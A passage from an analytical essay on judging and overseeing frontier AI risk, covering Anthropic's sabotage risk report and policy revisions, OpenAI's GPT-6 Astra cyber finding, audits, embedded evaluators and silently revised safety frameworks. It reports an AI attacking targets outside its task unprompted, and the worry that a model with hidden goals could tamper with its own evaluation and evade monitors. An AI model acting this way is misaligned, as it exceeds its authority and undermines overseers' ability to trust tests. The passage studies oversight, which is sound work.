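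This is a sensible response to an uncertain measurement. An engineer who doesn't know whether a bridge will need to carry 9 or 11 tonnes can build it for 11. But the report's argument relies on several other judgments. Anthropic argues that its training methods are unlikely to produce a model with consistent harmful goals, that tests found no such goals in Opus 4.6, and that the model could not have hidden them. The argument about training depends partly on experience with the previous model, which was very similar. Anthropic concedes that it could not defend every future model this way.

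One footnote shows how an expert's impression can become a number. Anthropic's researchers believed that their training tasks were too narrow to reward a model for seeking power, but they knew of no satisfactory definition of "narrow". They gave their training code to an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, and asked it to rate each task from 0 to 100, where 100 meant a highly worrying goal. None of the tasks it rated scored above 18, though the rating failed to run on a few. The scores let Anthropic check the impression across many tasks, but readers can't tell whether 18 is low without knowing how Opus 4.5 rates tasks that do reward seeking power.

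Anthropic concluded that the risk of sabotage was "very low but not negligible". METR had reviewed an earlier pilot report in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It received an unredacted copy of the new report, and in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) it found the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in places.

### The 2026 revision of Anthropic's policy

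On 24 February 2026, less than three weeks after releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0. Anthropic explained that models had clearly approached some thresholds but it was unsure whether they had passed them, which it called a "zone of ambiguity". In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also left the question unresolved, partly because more powerful models come out before such studies are finished.

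This ambiguity undermined one of the thresholds' original purposes. Anthropic had hoped that when a model reached a threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act too. A company that is unsure whether its own model is dangerous has little evidence to persuade them with.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) keeps written thresholds but no longer lists the exact safeguards that future models would need. It says instead that a developer should make a "strong argument" that its models will not cause a catastrophe. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on what its models can do, how they might cause harm, how well its safeguards work, and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. Staff experts write the report, other employees criticise it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide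 whether it is adequate.

The October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy had already replaced tests chosen in advance with a general requirement to show that a model was far enough from each threshold, because the best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. Version 3.0 extended this freedom to the safeguards.

Version 3.0 also weakened Anthropic's promises. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, earlier versions committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. It now promises to delay a highly capable model mainly if it has a significant lead over its competitors or if all of them have strong safety measures. Anthropic argues that pausing while others continue could make the world less safe, because the least careful developers would then set the pace.

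That argument is about competition and would apply even if the tests worked perfectly. A critic could therefore suspect that ambiguous test results gave Anthropic a convenient reason to drop a burdensome promise. Anthropic had introduced stronger safeguards in May 2025 while still unsure whether its model needed them, which counts somewhat against this suspicion. But those safeguards were feasible, and Anthropic says that those for later levels might be impossible for a single company.

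Anthropic also found it hard to write a threshold that experts could apply. Version 3.0 of its policy introduced the threshold of two years of AI progress in one year, and the company reworded it in April and again in July. The July text, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), explains what doubling the pace of progress means. If computing power and efficiency together normally improve ninefold in a year, two years of progress in one is an 81-fold improvement, because the second year's gain multiplies the first year's.

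The July revision also addressed a case raised in discussion, in which AI tools keep AI progress at its usual speed when it would otherwise have slowed to half that. The tools have then doubled the rate of progress relative to what it would have been, but an observer sees no change. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, since progress might simply continue at the same pace. An observed or expected doubling counts if it is "plausible" that automation is responsible for a substantial part of it. Someone still has to judge what is plausible, and Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

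According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in the Risk Report of August 2026 that the filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access. A capability score could not have revealed this, because it doesn't measure the safeguards around a model.

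In the same report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Readers can tell that its experts had become more worried, but not whether they thought the risk had doubled or grown a hundredfold. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi complained that Anthropic several times conceded a version of his objections without changing its conclusions. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust had gained the power in April to request an outside review, and he also wanted it to use that power next time.

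### OpenAI's finding on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's framework has a High level for cyberattack ability and a Critical level above it. In the April 2025 version, a model was Critical if, for example, it could find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached this level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September, less than a month later, it named Astra its first Critical model. Two days after that, it began to release a version that refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, and it limited access to the model's full abilities to a small group of testers.

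The August announcement meant only that OpenAI lacked enough evidence of safety, whereas in September it claimed that the model had reached the level. The September claim needs stronger evidence, but cyberattack ability is easier to demonstrate than the ability to replace a researcher. If a model finds an unknown flaw in a program, the program's maintainers can reproduce it. Someone still has to interpret words such as "many" and "well defended", as at the High level.

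Some outside evidence came later, on 28 September, when the UK AI Security Institute reported on tests of an early version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In a simulation, Astra attacked targets outside its task, without being asked to, in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures reflect what the model tends to do as well as what it can do, so they do not by themselves show that Astra belonged at the Critical level.

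### An index that Claude rated

In September 2026 Anthropic again expressed a judgment about automated research as a number. It estimated that the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" under human supervision rose from less than 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic noted that its own models had made the ratings behind the estimate.

Deciding whether Claude led a piece of work or only helped takes interpretation, because someone has to weigh who chose the question, who noticed the mistake and who decided to stop. A model can apply the same instructions to far more work than a panel of employees could read, but the resulting percentage can look more mechanical than it is, since it still depends on interpretation.

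A constant bias in Claude's favour cannot explain the rise, because it would also have inflated the February figure. If the true share in August was 10 per cent, a rater that wrongly credited Claude with 18 per cent of the remaining work would report about 26 per cent. The same rater would have reported at least 18 per cent in February, when Anthropic's figure was below 1 per cent. But the bias could have changed if Anthropic used a different model as the rater, or if Claude's newer work looked more independent than it was.

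Anthropic had similar worries about the tests of Opus 4.6, because its staff had used the model to debug the software that tested it. The company thought the danger was small because it had found no sign that the model had harmful goals. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* calls this circular, because a model with such goals might have interfered with the search for them. People could check the index by rating a random sample of the same work without seeing Claude's ratings and then calculating kappa, as researchers do for readers of brain waves.

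### How far this is trained judgment

Anthropic's employees had some of the training that "judgment" implies. Unlike most outsiders, they knew what a junior researcher does all day, but they had never seen a model that could replace one. Readers of the Gibbses' atlas learned to recognise a seizure from tracings of actual seizures, and astronomers compared each new star with standard stars above and below it on the scale. The employees could compare Opus 4.6 only with weaker models. METR also wanted to know how long each employee had used Opus 4.6.

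Two radiologists who disagree can look at the same film, but the 16 employees each considered their own area of work. The five who first gave higher answers may have been worse judges, or they may have had jobs that were easier to automate. Anthropic could have separated these explanations by asking several experts to independently grade the same records of Opus 4.6 attempting a week-long task. It did something closer to this in biology, where its staff and outside specialists read transcripts of the model's work on computational tasks.

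A small community that checks such findings has begun to form. A separate team at Anthropic criticises the capability assessment before the chief executive sees it, and METR found an error that readers of the published report could not have found. The community's outside members still depend on the company for access. METR, for example, could examine how Anthropic had interpreted the survey, but could not question the employees itself.

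Feedback is the weakest point. Practice with prompt, clear feedback is one of Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting intuition, and the survey could have provided some because it asked about the next three months. If one employee had put the chance of a replacement at 5 per cent and another at 40 per cent, and none had appeared by May, Anthropic could have squared their errors to give penalties of 0.0025 and 0.16. After a dozen such questions, the company would have begun to learn whose judgment to trust. But both employees would have ticked "below 50 per cent", so their answers could not have been scored differently.

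Experts on cyberattacks can learn from experience more easily than experts on automated research, because they soon find out whether an attack worked. It may take months to learn whether a model changed the pace of research progress, and by then the experts are judging a different model. A radiologist's experience stays useful because patients' chests look much the same from year to year.

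## Auditors, review and records: ways to hold the judgment to account

Even when experts seldom learn whether they were right, other people can check how they reached their conclusions. In AI testing, outsiders can do this as independent auditors, as evaluators working inside the companies, or as readers of published records. The usefulness of such a check depends largely on who chooses the reviewer, who pays, and who can overrule the reviewer or prevent publication.

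### Audits and the choice of auditor

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels to show readers how far they can rely on an audit. At the first level, the auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust. At the fourth, the auditor should be able to detect deliberate deception. The costs in the table are rough estimates.

| Level | Length | Access | What the auditor could still miss | Cost |
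|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of the model, some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Some of the system's internals, decision records, staff interviews | Problems in areas not sampled, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | All models, and any process or decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
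| 4, very high | Continuous | Hardware and training data, with surprise inspections by several teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has foreseen | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a minimum for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They think the third might be feasible in early 2027 and the fourth late that year, but only with large investments.

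The difference between the first two levels matters when a finding depends on staff opinion. A first-level auditor would mostly have had to accept Anthropic's summary of its survey of 16 employees, while a second-level auditor could have interviewed the employees and read the records of the decision.

Some contributors to the proposal work for organisations that assess AI models, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and so stand to gain from more auditing. But they want restrictions on auditors too, including waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the companies, and an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Their model is the board that Congress created in 2002 to oversee company auditors, after the energy company Enron collapsed. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million from the company in 2000 for its audit and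 another $27 million for other work, so it had a lot to lose by annoying its client.

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much the choice of auditor can matter. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) compares this system with one that assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a common fund and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. Auditors in the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show which mattered most. Inspectors could also check the auditors by measuring the smoke again, which is not possible for a judgment about whether a model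 could replace a junior researcher.

Brundage and colleagues want third-level auditors to be paid by someone other than the company, and they called for progress on new payment arrangements by the end of 2026. The White House accord of September 2026 did not require such arrangements. Six companies agreed to maintain internal controls, a team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord names no government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. The company can therefore choose its own auditor, and its own board decides what to do about the findings. The accord is also voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Because the auditor mainly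 checks the company's controls, Power's worry about audits that examine the paperwork more than the work applies here too.

Illinois will require audits from 2028, and California has turned to a registry of auditors. A legal requirement makes it harder for a company to avoid an audit, and the public can use a registry to see who the auditors are. But if a company may hire anyone on the registry, it can still look for a lenient auditor.

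Independence cannot improve a poor test either. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very hard to make test results informative outside the specific settings of the test. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write that outside evaluators often get limited access and information, and little time. The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the term.

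### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei pledged to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. Such evaluators could watch a model's training and talk to the staff who make decisions, instead of seeing only what a company has prepared for a visit.

Anthropic first named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic pays for Faculty's work and already had a joint business group with Accenture, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should do no other significant business with the companies they assess. The Enron scandal raised the same concern, because Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, also sold it consulting services.

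The right to publish was also in dispute. In *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Reuters reported that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it was asking only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports.

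Ten days later Anthropic announced better terms for METR. Six METR employees received office space, company hardware and access to internal systems, though not to customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing what they cover. METR had much weaker terms in its early work with AI companies. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes that work as a pilot of "informal" procedures without formal commitments on access.

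Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. It needs Anthropic's approval to publish, even though the company's own tests on this subject have been inconclusive. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more freedom after this review.

METR discloses on its *Featured Research* page that it accepts no payment for its evaluations, although companies give it access to their models and free use of them. In August it announced about $71 million in funding commitments, raised over six months. Anthropic therefore pays no fee that it could withhold, but it chose METR and controls the access METR's work depends on.

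Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. By law, a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners, and their agency can order it to change its practices, but the examiners generally have to keep their findings confidential. METR, by contrast, can publish its findings but cannot give orders. It is also far smaller. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, pointed out that large banks get whole teams of examiners with rotating staff. He expected six people to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents.

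Legal powers and permanent access did not always make bank examiners effective. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review its supervision of banks. In 2009 he reported that its staff were too deferential to the banks and reluctant to speak up. Evaluators who share an office with a company's researchers, and hope to be invited back, may find it just as hard to stay critical.

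*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger Zvi, describes the terms of agreements OpenAI signed with four outside groups on 16 November. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months examining whether models could secretly work against their developers. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, including evidence for their conclusions, but may not ask them to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. They may publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, they can say so and explain how this limits their conclusions.

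Zvi welcomed the agreements but argued that they fell short of Altman's promise. The engagements are short, the evaluators can talk only to certain people, and none of the four groups will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers in October, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them told CNBC, in *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), that they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, evaluators who rely on interviews will learn less from employees who fear dismissal.

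Outsiders with access have already found problems. METR's *Updates* page reports that a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found new vulnerabilities. OpenAI's engineers can confirm a vulnerability by repeating the attack. It is less clear that access improves judgments nobody can confirm this way, such as how much of a research speed-up comes from AI.

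### Tests with an expiry date

Reviewers also need a way to decide when a test has stopped being useful. In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Urs Gasser, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Fabienne Marco argue that every test loses value as developers and models adapt to it, so replacing tests one at a time is not enough. They want institutions that study how and why tests fail.

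One of their proposals is to use several measures that constrain one another, without merging them into a single score. Suppose a model refuses 80 per cent of dangerous biology questions and answers 95 per cent of harmless ones. After more training, it refuses 99 per cent of the dangerous questions but answers only 76 per cent of the harmless ones. The average is 87.5 per cent both times, although the model has become much safer and much less useful to biologists. Separate scores make the change obvious, but someone still has to decide whether it was worth making.

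Gasser and colleagues also want every major evaluation framework to have a sunset clause, so that a test expires on a set date unless someone shows that it still works. In the meantime, an oversight body would regularly check whether scores still track the ability or risk they are meant to measure. Warning signs include sudden saturation, nearly identical scores among top models, test questions that have leaked into training data, and gains on the test that do not appear in real use.

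Volkswagen's diesel cars show why it matters to compare test results with real use. The company's engineers wrote software that recognised an emissions test and changed how the engine ran until the test was over. The cars passed in the laboratory, but researchers began to uncover the deception when they measured the exhaust on the road. Evaluators can similarly compare a model's test results with its behaviour after release, though not for a catastrophe that has never happened. Methods for monitoring AI systems after release were also still underdeveloped, according to a March 2026 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology cited by Gasser and colleagues.

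Their other precedent is the Hubble Space Telescope, which NASA launched in 1990 with a mirror whose shape was wrong by about two microns. The contractor had tested the mirror with a badly calibrated instrument, and Gasser and colleagues blame the lack of an effective independent check. NASA's inquiry found that two simpler instruments had shown the error before launch, but the contractor dismissed their readings because it considered the main instrument more accurate. Several measures can constrain one another only if the person in charge takes disagreements between them seriously.

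Gasser and colleagues suggest that a regulator, a standards organisation, an academic laboratory, an audit firm or civil-society groups could do this work, but they admit that existing institutions are not ready. Each has an obvious weakness. Academics usually lack access to unreleased models, and an audit firm may depend on the companies whose favourite test it would have to reject. A regulator is more independent, but the European Commission's evaluation unit is small. The closest arrangement so far may be Transluce's agreement with OpenAI to examine the quality and coverage of some of the company's alignment tests, which are used to detect unwanted behaviour. The first assessment lasts six weeks, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

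An expiry date also creates a problem if no better test is ready. If companies may then release models without a test, they gain when the old one expires. If they may not, they will press the reviewers to renew a bad test. A sunset clause therefore has to specify what happens until a better test is ready.

### Records, and changes nobody announced

Published records let people check a finding without the company's permission, as the valuations of British life insurers did after 1870. METR has adopted some similar habits. In an appendix to its review of Anthropic's survey, METR explained how the two published versions differ. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, about a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, begins with a statement that, except where noted, none of the redacted information was important to its conclusions. Readers have to take METR's word for this,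 but they know that it considered the question.

Outsiders also need a record of the rules. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected all 43 available public versions of twelve AI developers' safety frameworks, and what the companies had published about each revision. He traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. He counted a change as material if it altered, for example, who must act, what triggers the duty or how binding it is. He then asked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would have learned of the change.

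Suppose a company had promised to test for biological risks every six months and now promises to do so every year. If its changelog says that these tests will be less frequent, Zhu counts the change as announced. If it says only that the company has revised its testing schedule, the change is partly announced, and if it says nothing about testing, the change is silent. He calculates two rates:

strict rate = (silent + partly announced) / all material changes

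lenient rate = silent / all material changes

Companies had published an account of their revisions for eight of the twelve pairs. Those eight pairs contained 392 material changes, of which 140 were announced, 134 partly announced and 118 silent. The strict rate, which counts partly announced changes as unannounced, was therefore 64 per cent, and the lenient rate, which counts only silent changes, was 30 per cent. The other four pairs all came from xAI, which had published no account.

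Across all twelve pairs, 75 per cent of changes to existing commitments weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. By the strict measure, companies did not announce 70 per cent of these changes, compared with 52 per cent of those that strengthened a commitment. Google DeepMind, for example, had illustrated one threshold with a doubling of the pace of research. It deleted the number and announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. Anthropic's version 3.0 contained 86 material changes, and Anthropic did not mention 27 of them at all in its account of the changes, including the removal of a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

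People who write a changelog tend to describe the themes they had in mind and overlook individual commitments. That could explain why many changes go unannounced, but not why changes that weaken a commitment go unannounced more often. Zhu thinks the pattern fits organisations that advertise what they add and are quieter about what they loosen, but he does not accuse the companies of hiding anything. The people who write changelogs may just be enthusiastic about the new parts.

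The strict rate is less reliable than the lenient one. Zhu was the only human coder, and he checked his work with Claude models, which are made by one of the companies he studied. Two of these models often disagreed with him about whether a change was fully or only partly announced. The rate also falls to 49 per cent when he counts whole sections instead of single commitments. Not every weakening is a loss to the public, since a company might reasonably drop a promise to run a saturated test.

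His findings still expose a problem for any system that relies on written rules. The bank clerk who refused a loan at 14 points could not change the pass mark, and the applicant could hold him to it. An AI company writes its own framework and can revise it, so an auditor who compares the company's conduct with the latest version may find full compliance even if the company has stopped doing something it promised a year earlier.

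The law covers part of this problem. Under California's SB 53, a large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Companies that signed the European code must record how and why the framework changed in a changelog, and send each update to the Commission's AI Office within five business days. Zhu thinks a company can meet both duties in general terms, and proposes requiring it to list every material change and say whether each one strengthens or weakens the commitment. He would also accept a redline, a copy that marks every alteration to the text. Anthropic published redlines for five of its seven revisions, but not for version 3.0.

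Someone also has to read the record of what changed. In May 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic had dropped a promise to define its next safety level before releasing a model at the current one. The company's version history did not highlight the change, though Obsolete later added that a redline (a marked-up copy showing the edits) linked from the same page did discuss it.

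### Reasons that outsiders cannot follow

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues in *Transparency is Surveillance* (2022) that making experts explain themselves can damage their work. He starts from Onora O'Neill's warning that people who must justify themselves in public may conceal their real reasons and invent more acceptable ones. Nguyen's greater fear is that experts will stop acting on their real reasons. Much of what experts know makes sense only to people with similar training, so if they have to justify every decision to the public, they may start making only decisions the public can understand.

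A biologist who reads transcripts of a model's answers might become uneasy because the advice, in which steps it warns about and which it passes over, sounds like that of someone who has done the experiment. If she has to defend her conclusion to a board or a newspaper, she may leave out this observation, which the company hired her to make, and accurately report that the model solved 14 of 20 problems.

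Nguyen still accepts that transparency exposes bias and corruption, and he thinks people need both trust and transparency, although the two conflict. His argument is mainly about explanations to the public. The biologist could explain her unease to another virologist, who could read the same transcripts. Brundage and colleagues use this difference when they propose that boards and, in some cases, regulators should see full audit reports while the public gets a summary.

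The argument is weaker when the experts work for a company that profits from their conclusion. An outsider cannot tell whether they left out a reason because it was too subtle to explain or because it was embarrassing. A doctor who relies on an unexplained hunch usually earns no more if the patient turns out to be healthy, and her profession can take away her licence. Employees who judge their own company's model may hold shares in the company, and no professional body could discipline them for a careless answer. They also lack the long record of confirmed judgments that would give outsiders a reason to trust their unexplained ones.

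An independent profession would deserve more trust than these employees, but not unlimited trust. The surgeons at Bristol belonged to such a profession, and Arthur Andersen's accountants were formally independent of Enron, yet both groups failed. AI evaluators do not yet have common standards, licences that can be revoked or secure income from outside the companies, so their independence still depends heavily on the terms each group can negotiate.

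Nguyen's objection applies much less to some records than to others. An expert who justifies a decision has to translate her reasons for people who may not understand them, while a company can list what changed in a framework just by comparing two texts. Zhu's list of changes would therefore do little to compromise expert judgment, but the justification that California already requires could encourage companies to give the kind of publicly acceptable reasons that worried O'Neill.
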